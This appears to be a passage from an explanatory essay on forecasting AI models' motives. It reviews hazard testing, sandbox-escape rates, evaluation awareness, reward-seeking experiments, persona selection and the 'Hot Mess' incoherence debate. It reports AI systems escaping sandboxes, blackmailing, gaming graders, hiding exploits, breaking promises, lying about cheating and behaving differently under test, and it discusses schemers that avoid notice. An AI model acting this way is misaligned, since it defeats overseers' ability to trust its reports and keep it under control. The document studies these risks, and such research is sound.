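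Claude drafted each piece of advice about dilemmas and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. The cases resembling the test never went through this rewriting. When the researchers left the rewriting out of the advice too, the bait-taking rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so advice about dilemmas is not enough by itself. Some of the advantage may come from better writing and not from the distance between the training and the test. The results therefore don't clearly show that teaching principles works and drilling examples doesn't.

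Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, although neither resembled the honeypots. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the benefit of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results don't establish the value of a known goal. The constitution describes what the model should pursue, but nobody had independently established that the model had learned that goal. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers about "Claude's" beliefs and about their own. The researchers also didn't use the constitution to forecast particular behavior in a new situation. They counted misbehavior, and the audit is itself a longer list of hazards. The experiments in this section all show the limits of ruling out hazards, but they don't show that predicting from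 a known goal would have succeeded, because none of them had an independently known goal.

### Why developers rely on exclusion anyway

Developers can test any model for a hazard today without knowing what goal the model has learned, and they can repeat the test on the next model to see whether the hazard has become rarer. The system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models report many such tests. The headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, include reward hacking, sandbox escapes, honesty, self-serving bias and publishing harmful content to public software registries.

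A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) highlights the drop in escapes in its headline. According to Help Net Security's account of the system card, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This large drop in an important behavior could be measured without determining either model's ultimate goal.

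The drop is useful to anyone deciding which of the two models to run, but it doesn't rule out the hazard. If each scenario carried an independent 3.1% risk, an agent that went through a hundred of them would have a 96% chance of leaving the sandbox at least once. Ordinary work presumably offers fewer temptations than these scenarios, but the test doesn't measure how many fewer. Given Kutasov and colleagues' results, it also matters how Anthropic achieved the drop. If it trained the model on similar sandboxes, the improvement may not extend much beyond them.

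Developers can also exclude a hazard without changing the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Fable's users benefit from those safeguards whatever the model's goal is, but an observer who sees Fable block a request learns little about what the model would do in Mythos, where the safeguards are looser.

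Models don't improve on all the listed hazards together, so developers have to test for each one. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent, but the same model went outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in longer conversations the model handled biological weapons better than its predecessor but did worse on surveillance and influence operations.

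Searching records of what models have done is another way to exclude a hazard, with less guesswork about scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as severe.

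This is about as thorough as exclusion can be, and the second search is much stronger evidence than the first, but it covers only situations that have already occurred. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes severe misalignment that pervades a model's behavior from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that the first kind is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It claims only that the expected harm from the second kind is low, and it lists among its limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The experiments with fish and Python strings seem to justify this lower confidence about the second kind.

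### When the model suspects a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic cautions that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. Being in a test may affect a model's behavior as the cues did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, except that this cue is present in nearly every test and absent in real use.

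Anthropic also checks whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and an AI judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5 scored 6 or more. It criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

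Suppose awareness also shaped the model's choices in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, that it always behaved well in those, and that the other 57% show its real behavior. The true rate of going outside the sandbox would then be about 5.4% (3.1% divided by 0.57), still far below 39%. This rough estimate would be unreliable if the judge misses much of the awareness, or if the scenarios that don't arouse suspicion also offer less temptation.

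Awareness of being tested could also make a model behave *worse*. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The task in such an exercise is to break into a simulated system, so a model that believes what it has been told may attack a real company while trying to do its task. It might also dismiss real warning signs as part of the test. The incidents left Anthropic less certain about its models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

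## Reward-seeking and other motives that look alike in training

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test may be trying to get a high score, trying to get released, or repeating habits it picked up in similar training tasks. All three could produce the same behavior in training, but each implies different behavior once the tests stop. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to work out which motives training could produce and how each would affect the model's behavior later. A motive in their sense, like a goal, need not be a desire.

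### How training selects a motive

Their account starts with "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the network that make certain actions more likely in certain situations. One example is a pattern that makes the model reach for trash whenever trash appears in the middle of its visual field. If grabbing trash earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that favored grabbing it. The more the behavior a pattern causes leads training to strengthen that pattern, the more influence the pattern has over the finished model.

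Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which patterns influence the deployed model, and the deployed model then affects the wider world. To judge a possible motive, Mallen and Shlegeris locate what it aims at on this causal chain and ask whether an agent pursuing it would also earn reward. An agent that seeks reward would, and so would one that seeks deployment, because it has to earn reward to be deployed. Even an agent that seeks as many paperclips as possible in the long run would earn reward, if it is capable enough to work out that it must be deployed first.

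An agent that seeks only to pass the correct tests would get slightly less reward than a reward-seeker, because some tests may be faulty and the reward model's score also counts. A flawed reward therefore puts the intended motive at a disadvantage during training.

Whether training strengthens some motives depends on what the agent can do. An agent might seek to raise the reward recorded in a log file. If it can do this only by passing tests, training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the file directly, it may do that instead, which doesn't raise the reward that training uses.

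Mallen and Shlegeris compare all this loosely to Bayes' rule. For two motives $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a training record $D$, the rule gives

$$\frac{P(m_1 \mid D)}{P(m_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid m_1)}{P(D \mid m_2)} \times \frac{P(m_1)}{P(m_2)}.$$

If both motives were equally likely to produce the training record, the likelihood ratio is 1. An observer who started out thinking reward-seeking three times as likely as paperclip-seeking will still think so after seeing the record, no matter how much training of the same kind it covers.

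How likely each motive is to begin with depends on what networks learn easily, and there are conflicting arguments about this. Many different long-term aims would lead an agent to seek deployment, which makes such an aim more likely. But an agent with a long-term aim has to work out that scoring well serves it, and training may remove reasoning that never changes the agent's behavior, which favors seeking reward directly. Real training also doesn't find the highest-reward behavior. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have gotten them more reward.

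### Three families in three new situations

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three families of motive that could all lead to the maximum reward in this simplified picture. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, deployment or something else closely tied to getting selected. Schemers want influence in deployment so that they can bring about something else, such as the paperclips. The third family is mixtures of narrower drives that together happen to produce well-rewarded behavior, like the maze agent whose pull toward the cheese depended on where the cheese was.

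The table gives forecasts for these families, with fitness-seekers split into two kinds. Most entries are based on Mallen and Shlegeris or on *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a later analysis by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Those marked "inferred" follow from the definitions instead.

| What the model seeks | A task that nobody grades | A grader it can fool | A chance at lasting influence |
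|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current task | Probably acts as if still in training | Fools it | Takes it only if that raises the current reward |
| Influence in deployment | Behaves well enough to stay deployed | Fools it, unless developers might notice and remove the model (inferred) | Plausibly takes it |
| A long-term aim (schemer) | Works toward the aim when it can avoid notice (inferred) | Fools it if a high score helps it reach deployment | Takes it |
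| A mixture of narrower drives | Does what earned reward in similar tasks (inferred) | Uses tricks it has practiced (inferred) | Depends on the drives |

As the third column shows, any of these models might fool a weak grader. A developer who catches one cheating has found a problem but has learned little about the model's motive, and so doesn't know what it will do when it gets more power.

What Redwood Research calls an honest test separates them better. Developers truthfully offer the model control over its own training in an isolated environment and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that seeks only current reward should accept, even if it knows that developers will then decline to deploy it. A model that seeks deployment should refuse, and so should most schemers. A refusal therefore helps to rule out the first motive, but it does not rule out the other two, which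 are more dangerous. The test depends on the model believing the offer, and developers who train against bad results may teach it to disbelieve such offers.

### Reward now, reward later, and approval

Knowing that a model seeks reward is still not enough to predict what it will do. In his 2023 work on scheming, Joe Carlsmith focused on models that seek reward on the current episode. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, which may not be the same as a conversation. If developers ask a model afterwards whether it cheated and reward it separately for a truthful answer, its answer is a new episode.

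Two models that cheat on a task in the same way may differ in whether they later confess. A model that seeks reward only on the current episode should confess, because confessing is rewarded in that episode. A model that seeks reward across all future episodes has a reason to lie, since developers who learn about the trick will stop it from working. This second model is much closer to a schemer, because its goal depends on what happens after the current task.

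Redwood Research expects a model that seeks current reward to report another copy of itself for misbehaving, if reporting earns reward. A model that seeks deployment might keep quiet, because developers could withdraw both copies. The forecast for the reward-seeking model also depends on how long it thinks an episode lasts. Seizing control of anything important is rarely a good way to score well on a ten-minute coding task, but it might be if the model treats its entire deployment as one episode.

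What a model seeks matters as well as the motive's time span. A model that seeks the number used to update its weights would exploit a bug that overwrites that number, even if its code failed every test and the log showed a low score. A model that seeks the grader's approval would have no reason to exploit the bug, but might write code that looks better than it is. A model that seeks to pass the tests might instead hardcode the expected answers.

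Training could also change a model's beliefs instead of its motive. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an agent that still tries to do what its developers want but has wrongly learned that they want hardcoded answers. It would stop hardcoding answers if the developers convinced it that they didn't want them, whereas a reward-seeker would continue as long as hardcoding was rewarded.

### Whether current models seek reward

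*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment similar to this last comparison. Telling a model in the prompt that the user wants something different from what a grader rewards is a poor test, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code that the user supposedly preferred.

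The researchers instead trained models on fake documents, a technique that also helped to plant the goal of pleasing reward models in Haiku. One copy of a model read that graders reward a certain Python style while users prefer the alternative, and a second copy read the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the style, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for}).$$

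The documents have to say that the two parties prefer conflicting styles. An early version described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, their choices changed comparatively little over training. This is good evidence that the later checkpoints hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents.

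Another test used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. In one condition, the documents said that graders reward finishing the task and the leadership demands honesty. In the other, they said the opposite. The middle columns below show how often the model broke its promise. The last two columns are calculated from those rates, assuming equal numbers of runs in each condition.

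| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | "It does what the grader rewards" is right | Best single guess for both conditions is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 58% | 68% |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 89% | 52% |

For the early checkpoint, an observer would have done better to ignore the grader and always guess that the model would keep its promise. For the late one, predicting that the model would do what the grader rewarded was very accurate, even though the documents said that the leadership wanted the opposite. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where the model had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports.

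This result comes from a single training run, and OpenAI never released these checkpoints. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled from the fake documents which quotation marks the grader preferred but not which ones the leadership preferred, so part of the effect may reflect which documents it remembered.

The evidence on released models is more mixed. On short Python tasks, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b favored the grader's preference on list-building style by an average of 33 percentage points, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 favored it by only 2. Redwood Research had separately trained versions of both models to cheat by editing test files, and those versions favored the grader's preference by 86 and 15 points. The increases are more trustworthy than the starting figures, because documents about graders may be more persuasive than documents about users. When Højmark and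 colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to please users, it still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations.

There is also evidence from other developers and evaluators. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model's cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model with that setup. This behavior clearly targets the grader, but it is compatible with every row of the earlier table.

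Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. According to passages from the system card quoted under the study's companion post, *Measuring reward-seeking via contrastive belief updates*, the changes mostly affected superficial habits of style and presentation, and the representation was less active in deployment than in training. Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behavior from suppressing it.

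Released models therefore track graders to some extent, and this affects some of their behavior, but no one has shown that any of them mainly pursues reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), which treats the danger as very serious, says that current misbehavior increasingly resembles fitness-seeking but is still somewhat incoherent.

### Habits that reward leaves behind

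Alex Turner, who led the maze project, argued in 2022 that a trained system does not pursue reward. In his view, reward builds context-dependent patterns into the network, and a system can earn high reward without representing reward.

The game-playing agents fit this well. The CoinRun agent could not observe its reward. The agent with the misleading partner could, but it kept following the partner as the reward fell. A forecast that this second agent would seek reward would have been badly wrong.

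However, those agents had no concept of a grader, whereas language models have read a great deal about grading. Mallen and Shlegeris add that narrow habits don't help much in an unfamiliar training task. If a model can already work out what would score well there, training strengthens whatever led it to do so, and over many varied tasks this favors a general motive. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b supports their argument. It was rewarded for passing tests and learned to edit the test files. A collection of separate habits wouldn't obviously explain why it also became far more responsive to graders' taste in list-building, which the fake documents never connected with editing test files.

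The two sides may each be right about different systems. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a model could earn nearly all the available reward by learning one habit for each.

### Characters learned from text

Another view is that a model's behavior originates in the text it learned from before reinforcement learning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters from text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what the model will do in a new situation, we should then ask what such a character would do.

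This is a natural explanation for why the models trained on insecure code misbehaved so broadly, since that training would favor a malicious character. It also fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a different name. Neither result obviously follows from reward-seeking.

But the Assistant character might be a reward-seeker. One transcript from the late o3 checkpoint contains the reasoning that, as ChatGPT, "we must produce code that would score well". A commenter on the companion post suggested that models' training data includes descriptions of AI assistants trained to maximize reward, and that reward-seeking may have become part of the role as a result. In that case, the persona view would explain where the motive came from, but the right forecast would still be that the model does what the grader rewards. *The persona selection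 model*, a forum version of the proposal, also leaves open whether anything outside the Assistant character could pursue goals of its own.

### Failures that follow no goal

Both views assume that there is something consistent to find. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question this for hard tasks. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into bias, the part that stays the same from run to run, and variance, the part that doesn't:

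$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, this share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. The pattern also held within single questions. When the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length, the longer half was markedly more incoherent but about as accurate.

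If a model fails differently each time, an observer who knows its goal still can't predict how the next run will fail. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

The measure doesn't support quite that much. For coding tasks, it records whether the model's program passes each test. If the program passes a particular test with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$, and it splits into

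$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Variance's share is then exactly $p$. A model that passes nine runs in ten therefore counts as 90% incoherent on that test, whatever causes the failures. A saboteur that deliberately failed one run in ten, chosen at random, would get the same figure.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* similarly objects that a model with tiny errors could be highly "incoherent" by this definition and still pursue goals very effectively. It also disputes the claim about larger models. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. In a reply, the paper's side conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's last author, revised the accompanying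 blog post to say that the measure is separate from a model's overall error.

Hägele and colleagues also restrict their conclusion. They believe the rewards in their tasks had no serious flaws, and they expect consistent error to dominate where rewards are badly specified and models are highly capable. Reward-seeking would do the most damage in those cases. Their result on long reasoning still suggests a limit on prediction, since even a correct account of what a model seeks may predict its average behavior much better than its behavior in any single run.

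### An observation that would separate them

The most informative experiment would reverse a released model's beliefs about what graders reward, using tasks unlike those in its reinforcement learning. Users' and developers' wishes would stay the same throughout, and in one condition they would conflict with what the model believes graders reward. The experiment would also vary the character the model plays and repeat every condition many times.

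If the model seeks reward, its choices should follow what it believes the grader rewards in all these tasks, whatever the character. If it has only learned habits, reversing that belief should matter little unless a task contains the cues that trigger them. If the persona view is right and the character isn't a reward-seeker, changing the character should matter more than changing the grader. If the failures follow no goal, they should vary about as much within each condition as between conditions, and averaging many runs should show no consistent shift.

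A model that shifts its behavior toward what the grader rewards could still be either a reward-seeker or a schemer, because a schemer also has reason to satisfy a grader that controls its future. Telling them apart would require the model to believe that the grader no longer has any power over it. Højmark and colleagues doubt that fake documents will keep producing such beliefs, since more capable models may notice that the documents were planted.
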